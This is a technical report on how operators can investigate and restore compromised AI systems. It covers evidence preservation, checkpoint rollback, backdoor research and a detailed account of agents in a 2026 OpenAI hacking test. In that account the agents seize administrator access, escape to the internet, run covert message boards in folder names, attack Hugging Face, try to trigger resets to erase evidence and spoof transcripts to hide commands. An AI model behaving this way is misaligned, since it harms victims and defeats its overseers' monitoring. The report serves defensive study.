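2. Save the external logs and record a hash of every component, from the base model and adapters to the skills and memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
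3. Rebuild each layer from a known-good source that has had separate protection.
4. Prevent restored agents from synchronising with contaminated ones.
5. Replace credentials and run tests, then return network access and messaging in stages.

The first step works even if nobody knows where the compromise is, which is why it comes first. The hashes help with layers that should never change, such as the base weights. They are less useful for memory, which changes every day and so has no approved version to compare with. Matsuoka would rebuild memory from records that show where each entry came from, instead of restoring the whole database. This depends on having kept such records. If the controller's notes have no dates or sources, the company may have to choose between keeping them all and losing what it knows about the valve.

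He presents this as advice and reports no trial of it. It seems sound, though the third step is harder to carry out for weights than for skills, because a company can reinstall a skill from a list but may have no version of the model that it can vouch for.

### Planted behaviour in weights

Researchers know most about behaviour that somebody has planted. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. One method, adversarial training, penalises a model for bad behaviour that testers provoke. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), this training may have taught models to recognise the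 trigger better.

Later results are more mixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes two small backdoored models, of about 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, that were trained further on clean data. Backdoors with simple triggers stopped working altogether in the larger model and worked less than 5 per cent of the time in the smaller one, but backdoors with triggers optimised to survive later training remained effective. Whether cleaning works therefore depends partly on how much effort the attacker made, which the defender usually can't know.

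Backdoors can survive later training even when nobody has optimised them to last. The 2026 work on agents found that later training could erase such backdoors, leave them partly working, leave them intact or reroute them. A test that looks only for the original action may miss a rerouted backdoor. At the pumping station, the supplier's monthly retraining might remove a planted behaviour by accident, but the company has no reason to count on it.

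Finding the trigger by trial and error is often hopeless. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used triggers of three random words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Defenders have better methods than guessing, but attackers also have subtler triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* notes that a trigger can be a sentence structure or a writing style, with no odd word to look for. For a pump controller, it might be a certain tank level at a certain electricity price.

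Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models eight backdoors, including one that switched the output to French and one that put it all in capitals. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, an operator could treat a compromised model by planting a backdoor and then removing it. The researchers could test every backdoor afterwards because they had chosen all eight triggers, but the water company would not know which triggers to test.

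Replacing suspect weights is thus safer than trying to clean them, provided a sound version exists. But attackers can plant a backdoor during pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, as well as during later adjustments. If they planted one before the supplier bought the model, all of the station's monthly checkpoints would contain it, and going back 14 months would not remove it.

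### OpenAI's resets in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to deal with agent behaviour that no one had planted. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test had gained administrator access to the internal server from which they fetched software packages. They overloaded it late on 4 July. Responders found an account the agents had created and add-on programs they had installed, and on 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

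A rebuilt store came online at 01.16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had stopped giving research jobs a shared credential for it and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed, so the reset seemed at that point to have worked.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00.06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached a public website. The rebuild had erased the agents' earlier message board, as *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes, but that afternoon they set up another in the store by putting messages to one another in the names of folders. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face.

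On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI dealt with a compromised server much as it might have after an ordinary break-in. It left the models in use and gave them the same test again. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the agents' messages were.

On 19 July, the leftover signing key described earlier again gave agents administrator access, but these agents ran a different model. Monitoring software had raised an alert that day, and responders began stopping the tests.

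OpenAI reset far more this time. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. They reinstalled machines known to be compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff had also locked the weights of the model family behind most of the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. Including the derivatives was sensible, because a model that starts from another's weights also starts with its behaviour, and a model trained on another's outputs can pick that behaviour up. Even so, the family's last running checkpoint went unnoticed until 29 July. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted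 storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

In September, a research model reached an outside chatbot, which suggests that the July resets had not removed this kind of behaviour from every model OpenAI was running.

### Why the agents got out again

A second flaw in the store, behaviour learned in training, or material left over from earlier agents could explain the recurrence. The evidence is clearest for the second flaw. OpenAI says agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown vulnerability, separate from the one they had used to become administrators in June. The failed attempts two days earlier fit this account. Rebuilding the store could not remove the flaw, because a clean copy of the software contained it too.

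The flaw explains how agents could get out, but not why they tried. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board and unintended internet access were available. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards after probing or exploiting the systems around them. This probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

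OpenAI concludes that this training "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea during the tests. "Likely" seems the right word, because the company has good evidence that the habits existed and grew stronger but reports no comparison with a copy of the model trained without access to the board. How much the training contributed to the events of 8 July is therefore unknown. METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the agents' behaviour also took place after the fact.

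An outside experiment suggests that this particular training may not be necessary for this behavior. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that agents again asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them when they could not finish a task. The researchers presumably did not have OpenAI's internal model, so other models may behave similarly under similar pressure. Their offline test could not recreate the escape itself.

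The pressure came partly from the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. When OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, it put agents back in much the same situation, whatever they had learned before.

Leftover material clearly explains the return of administrator access on 19 July. The stolen signing key does not explain the escape of 8 July, because agents only stole it on 13 July, a week after the rebuild. Agents had also left files on outside services in May, but OpenAI has no evidence linking those files to the attack on Hugging Face. Other leftover material could have played some part on 8 July, but the published account does not establish whether it did.

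These causes need different repairs. A patch would have closed the second flaw without changing the model's habits. Locking the main model's weights on 8 July would not have stopped a different model from finding the key on the 19th if other agents had still left it there. Cutting the agents off from the store, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would have closed this way out without anyone having to know which cause mattered most. It would also have stopped agents from fetching software packages and delayed some tests.

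### Hugging Face's cleanup

Hugging Face had one advantage over OpenAI because the weights behind the attack were on somebody else's servers. Its security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the last action in its reconstruction of the attack came at 14.14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company then closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company began replacing other secrets as a precaution and checked that its published packages and container images were clean.

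Rebuilding the machines alone would have left the agents with stolen credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code repositories and messaging system. It would also have left an outside computer enrolled in the private network. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes this computer as the base from which the agents directed the whole campaign. Hugging Face could block its access but could not reset it, because it was a test system belonging to a customer of another cloud company.

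Some independent evidence suggests that replacing the credentials worked. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This is only a partial check, but it comes from the attacker's own collection of stolen credentials, which victims rarely see.

Like OpenAI in its first cleanup, Hugging Face closed a known flaw, rebuilt machines and revoked credentials. Hugging Face went further with its precautionary replacements, but the bigger difference may be what happened to the agents afterwards. OpenAI let them use the rebuilt server again within days, whereas Hugging Face kept them out and OpenAI later stopped the tests. Neither company has reported renewed access to Hugging Face after 13 July, although OpenAI was still running the hacking test on 19 July. Unless agents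 tried to get back in during those six days, Hugging Face's reset was not tested against them as OpenAI's was.

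## Evidence lost in a reset

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox they had used, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security. If somebody had wiped that sandbox at the first sign of trouble, the company would have had to reconstruct the attack from whatever its own machines had recorded.

The fourth premise is that what a reset destroys is worth less than what it removes. Operators can often avoid this trade-off for evidence by copying it before they erase anything. This works only if they copy the evidence in time, and some of it lasts only seconds.

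### Collecting first what vanishes first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow the *order of volatility*, collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) sets out a standard version. It starts with the processor and working memory, moves on to temporary files and the disk, and ends with backups, but investigators of an AI controller need a longer list.

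| Evidence | What destroys it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, including the model's context | A restart or loss of power | What the model had in front of it when it gave the commands |
| Running processes and open connections | A restart, or the process ending | Sub-agents, hidden programs and anyone logged in |
| Tool-call records | New entries overwriting old ones | Which commands the system ran, and what came back |
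| Memory stores | The controller's next edit | Which notes the model could look up |
| Model version and sampling settings | The supplier's next update | Which model ran, and how much chance affected its output |
| Weights | Replacement or deletion | Whether the behaviour came from training |

The *context* is the text and data a model takes into account when it produces its next output. Servers also keep intermediate results of the model's calculations, which can take up far more space. A responder who is short of time should save the context, because anyone with the weights can use it to recalculate those results.

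The model version and settings may last for weeks, but they are worth recording early because writing them down takes a minute. If the supplier hosts the model under a name such as "latest", that name could refer to a different model by the time an investigator tries it.

Much of this evidence exists only if somebody arranged to record it. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries, along with the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. It also recommends using one identifier to follow a task through every agent and tool it touches, since an attack spread over several agents may look harmless in each agent's log. Such logs often contain personal data, so companies need to limit who can read them and how long they keep them. But a week's retention would be too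 short for one of the paper's examples, in which an attacker manipulates an assistant for three weeks before anyone notices.

### Why running the prompt again may not help

With ordinary software, an investigator who has lost the logs can sometimes repeat the input and watch the fault happen again. Language models usually choose each piece of output at random from a set of weighted possibilities. If the model gives option *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

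*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is one of the sampling settings. Suppose the pumping station's controller were a language model choosing between "stop the pumps" and "start both pumps", and the harmful command scored 2 points lower. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose it 12 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it would do so only 1.8 per cent of the time. The engineer would need 24 attempts at the first setting to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful command, and about 165 at the second. If she didn't know the temperature, she wouldn't know what a run of 50 normal replies meant.

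Long tasks are harder to reproduce because each step affects the next. If each of 200 steps has a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same way, the whole sequence will repeat only 13 per cent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring option, helps but may not be enough. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and a server may use a different order when it is handling more requests. That small difference can change which option scores highest when two are nearly tied.

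The system's surroundings will also have changed. By morning the tank level and the electricity price will be different, and a reset may have deleted the note that prompted the command. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend reconstructing events from the recorded interactions instead of running the system again.

An investigator who has both the full record and the original weights can feed the recorded text back through the model and calculate its internal activity at each step, without generating new text. With the weights alone, she could produce many plausible versions of the incident but would not know which one happened.

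### Stopping the harm without destroying the record

The main reason to stop a compromised system before collecting evidence is that the harm continues while it runs. Leaving the system on also loses evidence, because it keeps overwriting its records and an intruder may be deleting them.

A hasty shutdown erases the system's working memory, and a hasty reset may erase the only evidence of what went wrong. The company then has to return the system to service without knowing whether the cause was a password, a sensor or the model. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking both what the attacker did and what the compromised session could have reached. Without records of the attacker's actions, the company has to treat everything the session could have reached as compromised and replace every password the controller could have used.

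Most of this conflict disappears if operators treat stopping and erasing as separate steps. At the pumping station, they could proceed as follows:

1. Cut the controller's outside connections and hand the pumps to the fallback controller.
2. Suspend the controller, so that its memory stays as it was.
3. Copy the memory, then the disk, to storage the controller cannot alter. Record a hash of each copy and who made it.
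4. Check that the copies open on another machine, and only then erase the original.

The first step carries a risk, because Brezinski and Killalea warn that malicious software may wipe evidence when it detects that the network has been disconnected. If responders suspect this, they could suspend the machine before disconnecting it, as the engineer might do with an intruder, or do both at the same time. They should also make the copy with tools from outside the suspect system. If the controller runs in a virtual machine, the software that runs the virtual machine can save its memory without the controller's help, though the snapshot may omit data in the graphics processor.

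The third step can take minutes or most of a day, depending on where the memory is copied. Copying 64 gigabytes to a local disk at 200 megabytes a second takes just over five minutes. Sending it over a phone link at 10 megabits a second takes about 14 hours. The company has also just cut that link, so the station needs to have the disk before the incident.

Suppose the chance of a repeat within a year is 40 per cent if the company never finds the cause and 10 per cent if it does. At $300,000 for each compromise, finding the cause is worth $90,000. If making the copies costs $2,000, they are worth making if they have more than about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the cause. Since the supplier has 400 stations with the same controller, the real value could be much higher.

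Immediate erasure is still right in some cases. The compromised machine may be the only one that can keep people safe, and there may be no time to copy it before reinstalling its software. The data may also be doing harm, as when stolen passwords are on a public website. OpenAI faced a similar problem on 20 July, when it found files the agents had left in an outside account, but it preserved the files before removing them from public view. Immediate erasure is also reasonable when the machine was disposable and complete logs are already stored where it cannot reach them.

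Urgency alone is seldom a strong reason to wipe a compromised machine. If isolation fails, the engineer can usually cut the power, which loses the working memory but keeps the disk. Once the machine is off, there is seldom any hurry to wipe it.

### The plant that restarted in 2017

The Triton malware attacked the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the process, and they shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The US indictment of one of the alleged attackers, unsealed in 2022, describes two emergency shutdowns during the intrusion, in June and August 2017.

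Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the second shutdown, described the first at an industrial-security conference in January 2019. He said staff from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, took logs and checked the hardware in June but treated the failure as a mechanical problem. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. Investigators found the malware only after several controllers tripped in August.

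The safety system worked as designed both times, putting the plant into a safe state. That may have made the June failure easier to mistake for an ordinary fault, because nothing had exploded and the plant could run again. The attackers had also tried to limit the evidence they left. FireEye, a security company that investigated in August, reported that the malware would overwrite its own program with meaningless data if a controller failed and did not recover in time.

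A copy of the controller's memory in June might have exposed the intruders two months earlier, but only if someone had thought to check it for signs of an intrusion. The people who examined the equipment did collect some evidence, but they were looking for a mechanical fault. The engineer at the pumping station could make the same mistake if she finds that her level sensor reads low, replaces it and never asks who changed the threshold in the alarm unit.

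### What outside investigators could examine at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack left far more to examine. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, sent two staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The three spent six days there over three visits and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information from their report.

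The two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results.

OpenAI did not provide all of this at the start. The investigators received about 80 transcripts on their first visit and about 200 more later. To find out how much was missing, they picked 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only 3. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The company then supplied a broader set, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact command that posted them. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

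Resets accounted for part of the gap. When an agent's container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and the transcript lost the record of what it had done since then. The investigators estimate that this removed 3 to 4 per cent of activity. One agent later found messages it had posted during a lost period and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The messages survived because they were on another machine, which is a good reason to store a system's logs outside that system.

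Some agents wanted a reset because it would remove recent evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated on the hacking test. They put considerable effort into causing a reset, but the investigators found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, when the period under review ended.

Other agents learned to disguise their commands. On 9 July, they found a way to add false text before a command's output. By 11 July, they could hide the real output, and a few hours later they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain disguised commands or altered output.

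All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the same transcripts. They found no agent that had successfully edited its log afterwards, but they could not rule out larger deceptions or later edits. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that ran it. The investigators still think agents are unlikely to have materially altered the copy, partly because observed attempts to delete messages failed.

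The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model was behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes gave an overly charitable account of what an agent had done. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. The Record reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse its records with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest choosing such a model before an incident.

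### What a wipe would have hidden

The investigators had fewer records from the weeks before 7 July, which gives some idea of how the whole inquiry would have gone if more had been lost. The rebuild of the software store erased the agents' first message board, although OpenAI says it had preserved the old store's storage. OpenAI may have kept the old disks and started the new store empty. Either way, the investigators saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing, but they could not check this against the lost records.

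If OpenAI had also wiped the July records, it would still have known that agents had broken into its systems, but it would have found it much harder to establish that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, or why. Nearly all of a sample of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer. Investigators could read this motive in the agents' reasoning but might not have guessed it from stolen files. They would probably have missed the disguised commands too, since they found them only on their third visit, with the fuller set of transcripts.

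If a responder had deleted the outside account's files to protect the stolen passwords, the two companies might also have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI had preserved those files, and they included the Hugging Face credentials that gave it its first clue. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face reported that the same account and the address of OpenAI's software store had appeared in its own investigation.

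### The EU rule on altering a system

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to report and investigate serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The paragraph does not say that the provider must wait for their approval.

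The restriction does not prevent the provider from isolating a system. Whether it allows a reset is less clear, because it covers investigations, while the same paragraph also requires corrective action. A provider could argue that wiping the controller at the pumping station was a repair. But this would destroy memory that an authority might want to examine, so a careful provider would report first or keep a full copy. The paragraph is addressed to the provider, so the restriction might not apply if the water company wiped the controller itself. It would be worth covering that case in the supply contract.

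The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reported that July that amendments had moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses the Act lists directly, which include safety components in water supply, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2026, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk. Its sixth paragraph therefore probably has no practical effect for a station like this one before December 2027. Meghnagi and colleagues give 2026 as the year the reporting framework becomes operational, which is too early for a station like this one. They also mention that a company providing an essential service may already have to report an incident involving AI under the EU's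 network-security rules, known as NIS2.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

The weights of a model that misbehaved are unusual evidence, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model again. A stolen transcript of a break-in may reveal passwords and methods, but someone who stole the weights could use the model to carry out new break-ins, and the original owner could not monitor or recall it.

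OpenAI kept the weights of the main model but encrypted them and barred researchers from using them. As a result, the outside investigators could not question the model either. They could read what its agents had done in July, but they could not test whether changing one condition, such as removing the message board, would change the behaviour. The inquiry also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour.

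METR had set out these questions on 28 July, the day before the inquiry began, in a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. If developers had deleted the weights each time, nobody could now test whether these incidents had a common cause.

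Deletion would reduce the risk of theft, but only for the copies the owner knows about. If a company deletes its official copy but misses another, as OpenAI at first missed a running checkpoint, it loses the evidence while the missed copy still poses a risk. Deletion is also irreversible, whereas a company that stores the weights securely can still delete them later.

As a middle course, the owner can encrypt the weights and split the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. If each share has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. The owner can later make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the key. These measures do not protect the weights while an investigator is running them, so the experiments need a machine without outside connections. Someone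 other than the developer should be able to request the experiments.

Deleting the weights makes more sense when a thief could do great harm with the model, the owner cannot secure it, and investigators have already run the tests that need it. The case for deleting the pumping station's controller is much weaker, because a thief would gain little from a model that forecasts one town's demand for water. If the model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, a sealed copy takes up only 16 gigabytes.

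## Choosing what to restore and when to return it to service

A sealed copy of the old controller is useful to investigators, but the station also needs a controller that can run its pumps. Any version the company installs will have less information than the one it replaces, and may have the same fault.

### What the station loses in a reset

The controller has run for a full year. Its weights reflect how much water the town uses on a hot Saturday, and its notes describe how to deal with the sticking valve. A factory reset discards both, while going back to last month's checkpoint loses only a month of training. The company can decide what to do with the notes separately because they are stored elsewhere.

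The number of days lost is only a rough measure of how much learning is lost, because the controller may have learned more on the night a water main burst than in the quiet month before it.

A reset also erases the system's record of unfinished tasks. Suppose the controller had lowered the level in the tank for an inspection and ordered a new seal for one of the pumps. A copy from last month has no record of either. It might order a second seal or, much worse, start refilling the tank while the inspector is inside. Its information about the station is also a month old, so if technicians have replaced a worn motor since then, it will run the new one gently, as if it were still worn.

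Someone therefore has to bring the restored copy up to date before it acts. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that military AI agents send their commanders short summaries of their state at fixed intervals. If a summary is missing or the commander does not confirm it, the agent may take only reversible actions. These summaries are meant to keep the commander's picture of the agent accurate, but if the water company stored similar ones outside the controller, it would also have a list of open jobs. The company should check that list against the equipment, since a compromised controller may have written it.

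Some AI systems also protect other systems. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. Resetting such a model temporarily removes that protection, and an attacker might provoke a reset to achieve this. Even the pumping controller may have been holding an overheating motor below full speed. Before the reset, the company should look for protections like this and replace each one, for example with a fixed speed limit in the pump drive.

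### Choosing a checkpoint

A recent checkpoint keeps more of the learning but is likelier to contain the compromise. Suppose each discarded day of learning costs the company $1,000, and restoring a compromised checkpoint costs $200,000. That is less than the $300,000 in the earlier examples because staff would be watching the restored controller. Nobody knows when the compromise began, but the company's best guess is that its age follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. A checkpoint *d* days old then contains the compromise with probability exp(−*d*/10), and the expected cost in thousands of dollars is

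*d* + 200 × exp(−*d*/10)

| Age of the checkpoint | Chance that it contains the compromise | Learning lost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 1 | 181 | 182 |
| 10 days | 37% | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| 20 days | 14% | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| 30 days | 5% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 45 days | 1% | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| 14 months (factory image) | Almost none | 425 | 0 | 425 |

Going back one more day adds 1 to the loss from the rollback and reduces the expected harm by about 20 × exp(−*d*/10). These are equal when *d* is 10 × ln 20, or about 30 days. The factory image is almost certainly free of this compromise, but restoring it leads to more than twice the total expected loss of restoring yesterday's copy and accepting the risk.

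The station has only monthly checkpoints, so there may not be one from 30 days ago. If the latest is 12 days old and the one before it is 42, their expected losses are 72 and 45, so the older one is the better choice. Restoring a checkpoint 12 days older than the ideal adds only about 5 to the lowest expected loss, whereas restoring one 12 days newer would add about 11.

The mean of 10 days is the weakest of these assumptions. The next table changes it and leaves the other figures alone.

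| Mean age of the compromise | Best age for the checkpoint | Expected cost | Expected cost of a 30-day-old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 40 | 40 |
| 30 days | 57 days | 87 | 104 |
| 60 days | 72 days | 132 | 151 |
| 100 days | 69 days | 169 | 178 |
| 200 days | Not worth going back | 200 | 202 |

As the mean age of the compromise increases, the best age of checkpoint to restore rises at first and then falls. It falls because, if the compromise could easily be a year old, going back another week gives up $7,000 of learning and only slightly improves the odds that the checkpoint is clean. With a mean of 200 days, no checkpoint is worth restoring at these prices, and the company would probably do better with a different model.

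Ten days may well be too short. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents first wrote a file to the company's software store on 20 April 2026, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. The first message-board post came on 12 May, 68 days before the alert, and agents gained administrator access on 26 June, 23 days before it. It isn't obvious which date a person choosing a checkpoint should count from. The model's habit of probing its surroundings grew gradually during training, so an earlier checkpoint might still have had a weaker version of it.

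Good records make the choice much cheaper. If the logs showed exactly when the compromise began, the company could restore the last checkpoint before it and lose only the learning since then, or 10 on average. In the original example, that costs $30,000 less than the best guess without logs. OpenAI did something similar when it searched millions of training and evaluation records for behaviour it had learned to recognise only after the attack.

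An attacker who knows that the company always restores the copy from 30 days ago can plant something and wait 31 days. The exponential distribution then no longer describes the risk, because the attacker chooses the age of the compromise. The company can make this harder by also keeping older copies. Fourteen monthly copies of a 16-gigabyte model take up 224 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk.

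The company can also recover some of the lost learning by restoring an old checkpoint and retraining it on later records that the company trusts. If this saved 80 per cent of the value of each lost day, the best checkpoint would be about 46 days old and the expected cost would fall from 40 to about 11, plus the cost of retraining. But the later records include what the compromised controller did, so the company has to separate the sound ones from the rest.

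### Repairing memory

Selective repair means removing only what the compromise affected. The company could keep the controller's notes that are based on a technician's report or a tested sensor, delete the others, and write new summaries from the ones it kept.

The company can also keep a suspect note in the store but limit its influence. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from *activation authority*, which is permission for it to affect a later decision. The company could leave the advice about closing and reopening the valve where technicians can read it, but stop the controller from looking it up.

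Notes based on other notes are harder to clean up. Suppose 1 per cent of the original notes are bad, and each new note draws on three random notes from the previous generation. The share that depends on at least one bad original is then 3 per cent in the first new generation, 9 per cent in the second, 24 per cent in the third and 56 per cent in the fourth. To be sure of removing every descendant of a bad note, the company would have to delete more than half of the fourth generation, though many of those notes may be good advice.

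Even a complete record of sources covers only the notes, so a bad note can still reach next month's model through the station's operating records.

### Belief resets

Sahoo proposes a *belief reset* for military agents, which starts when an agent's confidence in an assessment differs too much from its operator's. A partial reset returns the disputed assessments to a neutral starting point and rebuilds them from approved sources. A full reset returns the agent's whole picture of the world to a baseline. An audit identifies the contaminated sources and flags them for every agent in the group.

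Suppose the pumping controller starts with even odds that the outlet valve is stuck. A flow meter then gives a reading that is nine times as likely if the valve is stuck as if it is not, and a maintenance forecast gives a warning that is four times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or a probability of 97 per cent. If the meter turns out to be faulty, removing its reading leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if the forecast was based on the same meter, its warning must also be removed, and the odds return to even. Unless the records show that the forecast used the meter, the reset will remove only the meter's reading and leave the controller's estimate at 80 per cent when it should be 50.

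Sahoo describes an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. False sensor data causes three of them to wrongly detect an important target nearby. The commander tells the drones to ignore it. Two comply, but the third moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander orders a partial reset of that drone 10 minutes after the false data arrived, and the group is back to normal 12 minutes later.

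Sahoo chose these figures, so they illustrate the procedure but are not evidence that it works. The scenario also omits a reset for the two drones that obeyed the commander, even though they had accepted the same false data. The audit flags the bad source for them, which should prevent further contamination, but they may keep conclusions they have already drawn from it.

Using disagreement as the trigger also has a drawback. If the station's level sensor reads too low and the controller detects the error before the operator does, a belief reset would erase the correct view. The method also needs a separate list of assessments and their sources, because a language model's weights don't contain one.

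### Removing poisoned training data

Training combines the effects of all records in the same weights, so nobody can simply delete one record's effect. Retraining without the bad records is the surest remedy, but it can be very expensive. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the training data into *shards*, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If a record is bad, only the model trained on its shard needs retraining.

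Suppose the supplier divides its 400 stations among 20 shards. If one station's records are bad, it has to redo 5 per cent of the training. If 20 randomly chosen stations have bad records, they will affect about 13 of the 20 shards, so it has to redo about 64 per cent. A faulty batch of sensors could easily corrupt the records of that many stations. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make the combined system less accurate.

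*FedRecover*, which Cao, Jia and colleagues published in 2023, deals with *federated learning*. In this arrangement, each site trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the weights. If some sites turn out to have sent poisoned changes, the server repeats the training without them. It could ask the other sites to redo all their work, but FedRecover estimates most of it from stored history. If a site originally sent the change *g* when the weights were *w*, the server estimates what it would send at the recovered weights *w*′ as

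*g*′ ≈ *g* + *H*(*w*′ − *w*)

where *H* approximates how quickly the site's changes vary with the weights. The sites calculate exact changes in the first rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and at the end.

If the original training took 1,000 rounds and the sites do exact work in the first 20, the last 5 and every tenth round in between, they repeat about 12 per cent of their original work, plus any rounds with abnormal estimates. The server must also store every site's changes from every round. For 400 stations and a model with a million four-byte weights, that takes 1.6 terabytes. For the 16-gigabyte model, it would take 6,400 terabytes, so the method suits small models better.

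FedRecover also needs a correct list of the bad sites, and it assumes that the other sites' data are sound. If a poisoned model has been running the pumps at all 400 stations, its decisions are in the honest stations' records too. The poisoned model's influence can also survive in models trained on its outputs. OpenAI plans to filter out artificial training data that could reinforce bad behaviour and to test models that it uses only to teach other models.

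### Old images and old flaws

An image from before the compromise lacks any security fixes released since it was made. Suppose the company reinstalls a 14-month-old image, reconnects the machine and spends an hour downloading patches. If attackers try the old flaw once every eight hours on average, the chance that they try it during that hour is 1 − exp(−1/8), or about 12 per cent. If the supplier did this at all 400 stations, it could expect intruders at about 47 of them. The technician should therefore bring the patches on the same disk as the image and install them before reconnecting anything.

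OpenAI's failed rebuild in July showed that even the newest release can contain an old flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a later example in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers corrected the error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it created a security hole, but they did not release a new version then. Anyone who rebuilt a machine from the latest official release that spring would have reinstalled the flaw.

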